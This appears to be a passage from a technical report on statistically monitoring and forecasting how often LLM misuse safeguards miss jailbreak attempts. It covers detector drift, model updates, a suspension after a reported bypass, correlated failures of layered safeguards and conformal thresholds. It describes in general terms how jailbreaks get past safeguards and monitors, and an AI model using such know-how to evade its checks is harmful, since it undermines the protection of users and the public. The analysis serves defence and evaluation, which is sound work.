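Sometimes the developer knows when the miss rate might have changed. It chooses the dates of its own updates, and anyone can look up when a new attack was published. The developer should list these events before looking at the misses. A test that compares the miss rates before and after one date fixed in advance has a critical value of 3.84. Trying every date in the middle 70% of the record and keeping the largest test statistic raises the critical value to about 8.7. Both figures assume that attempts are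 independent, but a single attacker can account for all of a month's misses. If the developer simulates critical values by shuffling the log, it is therefore safer to move whole accounts than single attempts.

A break in the miss rate can come from a change in the safeguard or a change in the traffic. If misses rise after somebody publishes an attack, the safeguard may be as good as before but face more attempts of a kind it always missed. Adding the attack family to the regression and running a fixed set of prompts through the system every week both help to separate the two explanations. If the miss rate on the fixed set stays the same while the live rate rises, the traffic has changed. To measure the effect of an update, the developer can also run the old and new versions side by side on random shares of the traffic, so that the estimate doesn't include the effects of other events that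 week.

### Nine months with an unchanged detector

The fullest dated record is *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which contains 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month's data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At roughly 390 attacks a month, that is an increase from about one missed attack a month to about 21.

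Weekly retraining cut the detector's miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it as though those labels were correct. Human labels did no better. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked because the attacks changed slowly. The detector could still label nearly all of each week's attacks correctly, so it could learn the small differences before they added up.

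However, the margin was small. In another test, Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month and allowed a false positive rate of 0.3%. The unchanged detector missed 4.5% of attacks.

| Retraining | Missed with the detector's own labels | Missed with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining every two months on its own labels was thus no better than leaving the detector alone.

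Self-training also failed on two families of automatically generated attacks that were absent from the data. Of the attacks that drew harmful answers, the retrained detector caught only 10% in one family and 14% in the other. A separate monitor, which checked whether a suspicious prompt could also draw answers to other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. The monitor did worse than the detector on familiar attacks, but its performance didn't decline over the ten months.

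These data are old, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. Much of the timing is also simulated. About 3,000 of the attacks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for what worked. The researchers drew ten attacks a day, favouring templates with many or fast-rising votes, and started each template on the day its votes peaked, although people had presumably used it earlier. One popular template that the detector didn't recognise could therefore produce most of a month's misses, so the 21 misses at the end are much weaker evidence than 21 unrelated ones. The published curve is an average over 28 days, which would make several small jumps look like a steady rise.

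A literature search found no comparable log of dated attacks from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence comes from simulating the arrival of new attacks or comparing successive versions of a model.

### Attacks from a source the classifier has not seen

When the data has no dates, researchers can simulate the arrival of something new by leaving a dataset out of training and testing on it. Fomin (2026) ran such a test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, the source of the gap of 8 to 16.5 AUROC points that Luo and colleagues cite. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal states of four open models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out.

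Results varied widely around that average. At one fixed threshold, the Llama classifier missed 1.1% of the attacks in one left-out dataset and 57.2% of those in another. A developer also could not have learned from one model which dataset would be difficult for the next. A classifier built on a small Qwen model missed every attack in the dataset where the Llama classifier missed 1.1%.

One possible reason is that most of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from. A separate classifier correctly predicted a prompt's source from Llama's internal state 89% of the time. But removing the shortcuts that Fomin identified hardly changed the result, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap, so the cause remains uncertain.

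The drop is much larger than the five-point rise in the 2023 data, but the two results are compatible because new attacks don't replace all the old ones at once. If a twentieth of attempts came from a source with a miss rate of 57% and the rest had a rate of 1%, the overall rate would be 3.8%. Results on left-out datasets therefore indicate how high the miss rate could be for a new kind of attack, while the overall rate also depends on how quickly people adopt it. Fomin's test has no time axis, so it can't measure the speed of adoption. It also leaves out attackers who design their prompts to evade the classifier, a harder problem that a later section covers.

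### Updates to the model

Updating a model can break a safeguard even if the attacks stay the same. Some safeguards are classifiers that take the model's internal state as input, and an update changes the internal state that a given prompt produces. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the internal states of two small models, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. They then added noise to those states to imitate an update. With enough noise, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, the level of random guessing.

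The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors were made with confidence above 0.8. A developer who watched confidence alone would have seen a modest dip even though the classifier had stopped working. Detecting the failure requires rerunning the classifier on a set of prompts with known labels after each update.

It is much less clear how small an update could cause such a collapse. The AUROC was near 0.50 once the noise passed a magnitude of 0.02, which Sahoo and colleagues equate with turning the internal state by about one degree. But their formula adds random noise separately to each of roughly 900 coordinates, which in total would turn the state by more than 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may change the state differently from random noise. The experiment gives good reason not to rely on a classifier's confidence to warn of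 failure, but it is weak evidence of how often updates break classifiers.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Harmful answers became more common in the GPT and Claude models and less common in Mistral's Pixtral models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. A change in traffic can't explain these results because the prompts were identical, but some of the difference may come from the panel of graders, which shrank from 17 people to 12.

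A fixed set of prompts can make a model look safer after an update even when it has become easier to attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for new attacks on each generation of Google's open Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. A developer who tested Gemma 3 with the attacks that had beaten Gemma 2 would have seen nearly all of them fail and concluded that the model was safer, even though new attacks succeeded more often than before. The search ran only three times per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but Gemma 3 did worst in every run. After a major update, the developer therefore needs new attacks as well as the old set.

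Newer commercial models show the same unevenness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, which faced only half as many families of attack. By contrast, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took 40 times as long to break on biological misuse. The institute still found universal attacks on every system it tested. A later version number is therefore no basis for forecasting a lower miss rate.

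Even a repair aimed at one family of attacks needs testing against the others. Some detectors score a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, and Tehabsim and colleagues found that changing those examples to catch more of one family could make a detector miss more of the others. A developer who tracked only that family would record an improvement and overlook the additional misses elsewhere.

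### How long the developer has to respond

If nobody can foresee a jump in the miss rate, the harm depends on how long the jump lasts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines this for a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit, and this one includes a simulation of what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

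The simulation starts misuse attempts at random times spread evenly over the period. Each attempt lasts a random length of time, and its chance of success grows with the time spent, slowly while the safeguards work and faster without them. On a chosen day, somebody releases a universal attack, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk rises after the release and then levels off at a higher level than before.

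In the published example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because a novice needs weeks or months to make progress. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so the risk stays below the limit. Both figures are illustrative, since Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and the three-month figure depends on their example's settings.

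The simulation makes three assumptions. The first, that a model with broken safeguards is as useful as one without any, is probably cautious, since getting past safeguards usually takes some effort even with a known method. The second, that a person's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and on the model, is a simplification that could err either way. The third, that the release doesn't change how many people try or when, is the most doubtful. A working attack that anyone can copy may well attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, and others may hurry to use it before the developer fixes it.

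A rough calculation, ignoring the risk that existed before the release, shows how much this matters. Suppose the added risk grows in proportion to time and reaches the limit after three months. If the release tripled the number of attempts, the risk would reach the limit after one month, leaving the developer no margin. If the added risk instead grew with the square of time, because attempts take a while to succeed, it would take nine times as many attempts to use up the margin.

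The month also has to cover the time it takes to notice the attack. If the promised miss rate is 2% and the true rate has doubled to 4%, the betting test described earlier needs roughly 400 harmful attempts on average to reject the promise. At ten labelled attempts a day, that takes 40 days, before any repair begins. Alarms designed to detect a change in traffic may be faster, but the hypothetical developer relies mainly on other sources. It keeps testers at work throughout the deployment, pays rewards for reported attacks and buys other attacks on black markets. It also retrains its models every 24 hours on whatever it has found. Judging by the 2023 data, daily retraining would keep up with gradual change, but it can't repair a weakness that nobody has found.

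The events of June 2026 provide a partial test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, suspended it on June 12 and restored access on July 1, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The suspension followed a US government order, which Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs* traces to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The repair took less than three weeks, and nobody outside Anthropic could use the model in the meantime. But a government forced the shutdown, and the 99% figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

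Other cases suggest longer delays. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's claim that an attack on Anthropic's chatbots described in July still worked and that the company had not answered emails. This is one person's account, but if it is right, the attack kept working for longer than the three months in the simulation. A developer can also be slow to notice a failure that involves no attacker, since the classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms for about eleven months.

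Even a response within a month would be too slow for some kinds of harm. The simulation's three months come from how slowly the novice works. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause serious damage. If somebody could cause such damage in a few days, the developer would have to stop the first attempts, which are the hardest to predict from past misses.

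## Testing whether one miss predicts another

A second attempt should be easier to predict than a first, because the defender has seen the first one's outcome. In the running log, 25% of attempts immediately after a miss got through, compared with 2.2% of those after a stopped attempt. Christoffersen's independence test detected this difference, but it doesn't show why misses cluster, and the right response depends on the cause.

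### Reused methods or weak prompts

The misses may cluster because somebody who has found a working method sends it again or passes it on, so one miss leads to others. They may also cluster because some prompts were weak points all along and several of them arrived together, in which case no miss affected any other. Economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year, perhaps because a spell without a job makes the next job harder to find, or perhaps because the same people were always at greater risk.

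Differences between prompts are enough on their own to make one miss a strong predictor of another. Suppose 4% of prompts get through half the time and the other 96% never do. The average miss rate is 2%. Anyone who has just seen a prompt get through knows that it belongs to the 4%, so the same prompt has a 50% chance of getting through again, even if the tries are independent and nobody has learned anything from the first one. In general, if each prompt has its own miss probability q, and the average of q is p, then

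chance that a prompt which got through does so again = (average of q²) / p = p + (variance of q) / p.

In the example, this is (0.04 × 0.5²) / 0.02 = 0.5. It equals p only if every prompt has the same miss probability.

The 50% applies to a repeat of the same prompt. If prompts arrive in random order, the next attempt is probably unrelated and has the usual 2% chance of a miss, so the log contains no runs of misses. Weak prompts produce runs only when similar attempts arrive close together, such as when one person keeps rewording a request.

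If people are reusing a method, fixing the fault quickly after the first miss prevents later ones. If the prompts were weak all along, the developer could have found them by testing before anybody used them, and responding quickly to one miss doesn't fix the other weak prompts.

Real prompts don't divide neatly into two kinds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume instead that the success probabilities of harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Repeated tries on one request are independent. After k successes in n tries, the chance that the next try succeeds is then

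(α + k) / (α + β + n).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values used in one simulation, an untried request has a 9% chance of succeeding. That chance rises to 26% after one success and falls to 7% after one failure.

The same model forecasts the share of requests that will succeed at least once if attackers keep trying. When the number of tries N is large, the share that has never succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. Ten times as many tries would shrink the remaining 40% by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, to 16%, so the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the forecast would be 99.99%. When the researchers used 100 tries per request to forecast results at 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared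 with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

Differences between requests can therefore account for a lot of repeated success. But the researchers made every try independent, which ruled out reuse, so their results can't show how much attackers on a real system gain from reuse.

### Shuffling only within groups

To find out whether known differences explain the runs, the developer can group the attempts by something it knew in advance, such as their language, and repeatedly shuffle the outcomes within each group. The attempts themselves stay in their original order. Each group keeps its own miss rate, so the shuffling preserves any runs that come from differences between groups. If the real log still has more adjacent misses than nearly all the shuffled logs, the groups don't explain its runs.

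In the running log, 200 attempts had the chosen feature and a miss rate of 8%, while the other 800 had a miss rate of 1.5%. This difference would produce the most adjacent pairs if all 200 attempts with the feature came in one block. Even then, the expected number is only about

200 × 0.08² + 800 × 0.015² = 1.5.

The log has seven adjacent pairs of misses. In this worst case, shuffling the attempts within each of the two groups would produce seven or more such pairs about once in 9,000 tries. The feature helps predict which attempts get through, but it doesn't explain why the misses come in runs.

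That still doesn't prove reuse, because the test removes only the differences that the developer recorded. If one account keeps asking about a subject on which the safeguard is weak, and nobody logged the subject, the resulting run of misses would look exactly like reuse. Grouping by subject as well would help, but it would spread the 28 misses over more groups, and a group with fewer than two misses provides almost no evidence about runs.

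Some groupings would also hide the effect the developer is looking for. An attacker might fail 80 times and then find a method that works 20 times in a row. Shuffling outcomes within the account scatters the 20 successes, so the original run stands out by comparison. But shuffling within each method changes nothing, because every attempt with the successful method got through and every other attempt failed.

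An experiment would give a clearer answer than shuffling. A developer that pays people to attack its system could tell a random half of them which methods have worked so far. If that half succeeds more often on the same requests, the difference is due to reuse of those methods.

Both explanations may hold at once, and a forecast can use both. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hourly price movements in markets where people bet on events. Models that used known features, such as the current price and the time left until the event, did better than standard models that used only recent movements. A combination did best. In it, the features set the general level of risk, and recent movements corrected the timing of violations, which are price movements beyond the forecast limits. A developer could likewise set the expected miss rate from the features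 of a prompt and raise it for a while after each miss.

### Dependence within a conversation

A language model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, so conversations are a natural place to look for dependence. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) described refusals with the same two-state chain that Christoffersen's test uses. They gave three open models series of questions from two collections of sensitive requests and recorded whether each answer was a refusal.

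| Collection | Next request answered, after an answer | Next request answered, after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 67% | 10% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 70% | 11% |

These differences are more than twice as large as the difference in the running log. "Answered" means only that the reply contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so some answers may have been harmless.

However, the researchers had ordered the questions so that similar ones came next to each other. A model with no memory would show the same pattern if it answered questions on some topics and refused them on others. When consecutive questions were on unrelated topics, the dependence weakened, which is consistent with both explanations. One way to separate the explanations would be to ask a model the same question both after it had answered the previous request and after it had refused it.

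The early turns of a conversation might also help predict a miss. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) had a language model conduct 7,525 attack conversations with four open models, each lasting up to eight turns. They converted each message into a list of numbers reflecting its words or meaning, and treated each conversation as a path through the resulting points. Classifiers used the shape of the path to predict whether the attack would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.991.

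Nearly all of that came from the length of the conversations. Failed attacks ran for all eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. From the first two turns alone it was 0.61, only slightly better than guessing. Llama Guard 4, a classifier that looks for harmful content, scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four.

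Even the 0.61 is hard to apply to a live system. The six-turn requirement kept about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successful attacks, and a defender at turn two doesn't know which conversations will last that long. Every conversation was also an attack using the same strategy. The score helps to tell successful attacks from failed ones, but nobody has shown that it can tell attacks from ordinary conversations. It might help a developer choose which suspicious conversations to send to a slower classifier.

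If an attacker gets past the safeguard once, gets what they wanted and leaves, they never produce a second miss, so a safeguard with a serious weakness can have a log without any runs of misses.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

If some prompts are weaker than others, a developer can measure how weak each one is and use the results to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that Jones, Tong and colleagues developed at Anthropic to do this.

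The developer starts with a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts of the kind it expects in use. For each prompt it estimates the probability q of a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. It converts every q into a score,

score = −ln(−ln q),

which rises as q rises. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives the score to expect from the worst of 100,000 prompts, and reversing the formula turns the score back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century.

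For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts each have at least a 10^−6 probability of drawing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−4. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The threshold is then 10^−2.67 for the top 0.01% and 10^−1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 prompts should draw a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of the original 1,000.

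Jones and colleagues tested the method with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for fitting a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts are still useful to a developer that would otherwise have seen no failures and assumed there would be none.

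Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote whole answers and a keyword search identified the harmful ones. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

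The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample and that attackers don't adapt. It also treats answers as independent once each prompt's probability is known. The chance of at least one failure is then

1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_n),

so 1,000 prompts with a probability of 0.1% each produce at least one failure 63% of the time. If people can reuse a method only after it has first worked, reuse doesn't change that figure. But it can turn one failure into hundreds, which this calculation doesn't cover.

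If a prompt draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, estimating that probability takes tens of thousands of tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces the number of tries by a factor of 10 to 20. The researchers altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. An answer that the copy gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. Auditors who read a larger share of suspicious traffic than of other traffic correct their counts by the same principle.

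Measuring such small probabilities can make a model look much less safe. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. Over 10,000 tries per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewording changed the probabilities by several orders of magnitude, so a developer that tests one wording learns little about others. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another small model, was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

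Many wordings together are more informative than one. The researchers used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst probability among the rest, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that a developer can make such forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not whether it can do so for new requests.

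Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and the AI company Goodfire, developed a method that needs even less sampling. They blended a small Qwen model with a version that seldom refuses, measured how often several blends complied with a harmful request, and extended the trend to the unaltered model. Among requests that had failed 100 times in a row, the method was as good as plain sampling at identifying which would eventually succeed, and it used up to 30 times fewer tries. The trend is an observed regularity and may not hold for other models. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may depend more on which prompts are in a collection than on how a model's answers vary. If so, a developer would need to fit a new line for each new kind of traffic.

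### Layers that miss the same attempts

How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on whether a miss by one layer predicts a miss by the next. If two layers examine the same attempt and miss with probabilities p_1 and p_2, the chance that both miss is

p_1 p_2 + ρ √[p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)],

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two layers that each miss 10% of attempts, independence gives 1%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. In that case, an attempt that has got past one layer has a 55% chance of getting past the other. The extra layer still nearly halves the miss rate, but a developer that multiplied the two rates would have expected a tenfold reduction.

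With more than two layers, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine how often all of them miss. Suppose three layers each miss half of all attempts, and the misses of any two layers are independent. The share of attempts that gets past all three can still be anything from 0% to 25%.

Misses can be highly correlated between two layers that have nothing in common except the prompts they often miss. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing any prompt in the same 4%, independently of the other layer, and stops everything else. Each then has a miss rate of 2%. Both miss 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1% of prompts, which is 25 times the 0.04% a developer would get by multiplying their miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.49.

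Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure such correlations. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and attacked it in pursuit of 100 harmful goals. The safeguards included a screening classifier, filters that look for unusual text and two detectors that read the model's internal state. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier discussions mixed up three quantities.

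| Question | What they compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reach the same goals past both safeguards? | Separate attacks, each adapted to one safeguard | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the classifier |
| Do both safeguards miss the same prompt? | Both safeguards on identical prompts | Correlations from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| What gets past the whole system? | Attacks on the assembled layers | 2% of attempts with all seven layers, 57% without the classifier |

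The formula for joint failure uses the correlation between two safeguards' misses on identical prompts. Separate attacks on the two safeguards can reach the same goal with different prompts, even if each safeguard would have stopped the prompt that got past the other.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the goals it reached in one run correlated at 0.620, on average, with those it reached in another. Two safeguards that did nothing would show about the same correlation, so a correlation of 0.65 between two safeguards is weak evidence that they share a weakness. No pair exceeded the no-safeguard baseline by more than 0.026, and the three estimates of that baseline differed by up to 0.094.

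This is probably because some goals are easier to reach than others. When the researchers adjusted for how often the attack reached each goal with no safeguard, the average correlation among pairs that didn't include the classifier fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the goals accounted for 71% of the association. On Llama-2, a model that refuses more readily, difficulty accounted for 34%, but successful attacks were so rare that the baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

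The safeguards' failures are still correlated, at about 0.62. The study can't establish what causes this remaining correlation, or whether a particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness. The method works worst for good safeguards, because a layer that stops almost everything leaves too few misses to correlate. The classifier let through only 3% of attempts under the main attack but 19% under a second kind of attack that used about a thirtieth as many tries, so a correlation measured under one attack may not hold under another.

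Four of the seven safeguards passed the model's own answer through almost unchanged, so they failed together. This explains the highest correlations on identical prompts. Running the same prompts without any safeguard is an easy way to detect this problem.

When the six weaker layers were tested separately, 47% of the goals got past all of them, so the forecast for the six together was 47%. In fact, 57% of attacks got past the six together. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them helped less than the forecast suggested. In one test, the full set of seven also refused 83% of harmless requests, whereas at least one layer had refused 60% when each was tested alone. Attacking the whole system therefore gives a developer a better basis for a promised miss rate than any calculation from its parts.

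### Errors across the steps of an agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, and an error at one step may predict an error at the next. If an error at any step makes the task fail, this correlation makes failure less likely, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer tasks. With two steps that each go wrong 10% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 19% if the errors are independent and 14.5% if their correlation is 0.5. Correlation makes redundant layers more likely to fail, because they fail only when all of them miss.

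*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this correlation in agents that look for intrusions in computer networks. One step classified the traffic and the next identified the type of attack. Across six open language models and two datasets, the correlation averaged 0.30 but varied widely between tasks.

Li also tested where the correlation came from by comparing a model's errors at one step with its own errors at the next, with another model's errors on the same cases, and with errors on different cases. The results indicated that some cases were hard at both steps, whichever model handled them, and that using the same model for both steps added no further dependence. This agrees with what Alotaibi and Ahmed found about difficult goals, although Li studied ordinary classification errors, not a safeguard under attack.

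A system's design can also create a correlation. In an earlier version of the task, the category chosen at the first step determined which labels were available at the second, so a wrong category made a wrong label almost certain. The measured correlation was close to 1. Li got the lower figures only after making the second task independent of the first step's answer.

Misusing an agent may take several harmful steps, each of which has to get past the safeguard. Suppose a plan needs five harmful answers and the safeguard misses 2% of requests. If the misses were independent, all five requests would get through about three times in a billion. But suppose instead that the safeguard misses half the requests in 4% of plans and none in the rest. All five would then get through in 0.04 × 0.5^5 of plans, or one in 800. The miss rate per request is 2% in both cases, so a developer can't use it to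 forecast how many plans will succeed without also measuring how the misses depend on each other.

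## What a conformal guarantee promises about a safeguard

The tests so far check a promised miss rate against a log. A developer can also choose the miss rate first and set the classifier's threshold to match. Conformal prediction sets the threshold this way, and its bound on the miss rate holds for any classifier, provided that the calibration prompts and the new ones are exchangeable. But the bound applies only to an average, so the guarantee is weaker than it seems.

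### Setting the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives higher scores to prompts that look more harmful. The developer scores n prompts known to be harmful, sets a threshold at the k-th smallest score, and blocks every prompt that scores at or above the threshold.

When a new harmful prompt arrives, the safeguard misses it only if it scores below the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score is then among the k lowest of all n + 1 scores. If the prompts are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, so

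chance of a miss ≤ k/(n + 1).

With 99 calibration prompts and k = 5, the chance is at most 5/100, or 5%, and exactly 5% if no two scores are equal. To promise a rate p, the developer takes the largest whole number k that is no greater than p(n + 1). A promise of 2% therefore requires at least 49 calibration prompts, because with fewer, even k = 1 gives a bound above 2%.

This procedure is called split conformal prediction because the developer trains the classifier on one part of the data and calibrates it on another. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the bound holds for any scoring rule. Even a classifier that scored prompts at random would miss at most 5% of harmful ones, but it would also block about 95% of harmless ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the same idea to aircraft, setting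 a warning system's threshold so that only a chosen share of the flights that become unsafe do so without advance warning.

Some failures are a matter of degree. If an attacker asks for ten harmful steps and gets three, the developer may want to count that as a loss of 0.3. Conformal risk control covers such cases, as long as raising the threshold can never reduce the loss. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes it as an extension of conformal prediction to the expected value of a loss. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer picks the highest threshold for which

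(total loss on the calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ p.

With 99 calibration cases and a bound of 5%, the total loss can be at most 4. If every loss is 0 or 1, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, as before, because four calibration prompts score below it.

The developer could calibrate on harmless prompts instead, which would limit false positives but leave the miss rate uncontrolled. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did this for email filters, using 2,000 legitimate emails and a 1% limit on false positives. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked for the probability that an email was phishing, gave only 11 different answers across the whole collection. A threshold tuned in the ordinary way flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the phishing and spam, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%.

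GPT-4o gave only ten different answers, and its conformal threshold caught 56.4%. With so few distinct scores, moving the threshold by one step changes the verdict on a large block of emails, so the filter may have to flag far fewer legitimate emails than its limit allows. Averaging three varied answers per email produced 105 different scores, and the filter then caught 73.2% while flagging 0.5% of legitimate emails. If a safeguard is instead calibrated to limit misses, and many harmful prompts share the threshold score, it has to block all of them, along with every harmless prompt that has the same score.

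The guarantee also holds only if the developer finalizes the classifier before calibrating it. If the developer tries ten classifiers on the same calibration prompts and keeps the one that looks best, the bound no longer applies to that classifier, because its good results may be partly luck. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a fresh calibration set after every update to the classifier.

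The source of the harmful prompts matters even more. The easiest ones to collect are those the safeguard has already blocked, all of which score above the old threshold. Suppose the old threshold missed 5% of harmful prompts. If the developer recalibrates to a 5% miss rate using only blocked prompts, the new threshold misses the same 5% plus another 5% of the remaining 95%, for a total of 9.75%. The guarantee holds only for prompts exchangeable with the calibration prompts, and the ones attackers send are not.

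### The miss rate of the threshold in use

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer draws only one set and deploys one threshold, whose true miss rate may be higher or lower than 5%. If the prompts are independent draws from one source (a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability) and no scores are equal, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 99 prompts and k = 5, this is Beta(5, 95).

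| | 99 prompts, k = 5 | 1,999 prompts, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of the true rate | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 6% | 28% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 8% | 9.5% | less than one in a million |
| Chance that Kupiec's test rejects 5% after 1,000 attempts | 56% | 11% |

The last row shows how a count test can reject a threshold whose guarantee is true. The conformal guarantee is about the procedure that produced the threshold, and it holds on average over many calibration sets. Kupiec's test checks whether this particular threshold misses 5% of attempts. With 99 calibration prompts, the threshold's miss rate usually differs from 5%, and 1,000 attempts are enough for the test to detect the difference. In more than half of the rejections, the safeguard missed fewer than 5% of attempts.

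A fair test of the procedure has to allow for chance variation in the calibration set. With 1,000 attempts and a promised miss rate of 5%, an ordinary one-sided test rejects at 63 misses or more. If the threshold was set with only 99 prompts, the limit has to rise to 93 misses to keep the risk of rejecting a sound procedure at 5%. The higher limit lets more bad thresholds pass, and a user of the safeguard may reasonably not care whether a bad threshold came from a sound procedure.

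It is usually better to make a stronger promise. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives an exact rule for choosing k so that the deployed threshold itself probably meets the limit. Its true miss rate exceeds p with probability at most δ if

P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ.

A developer with 1,999 calibration prompts can be 95% sure that the true miss rate is at most 5% by setting the threshold at the 84th smallest score instead of the 100th. The average miss rate is then 4.2%. With only 99 prompts, the threshold has to be at the second smallest score, which lowers the average miss rate to 2% but causes many more false positives. To be equally sure of a 2% limit, the developer needs at least 149 calibration prompts, which is also the number of attempts without a miss needed to confirm the repair in the running log.

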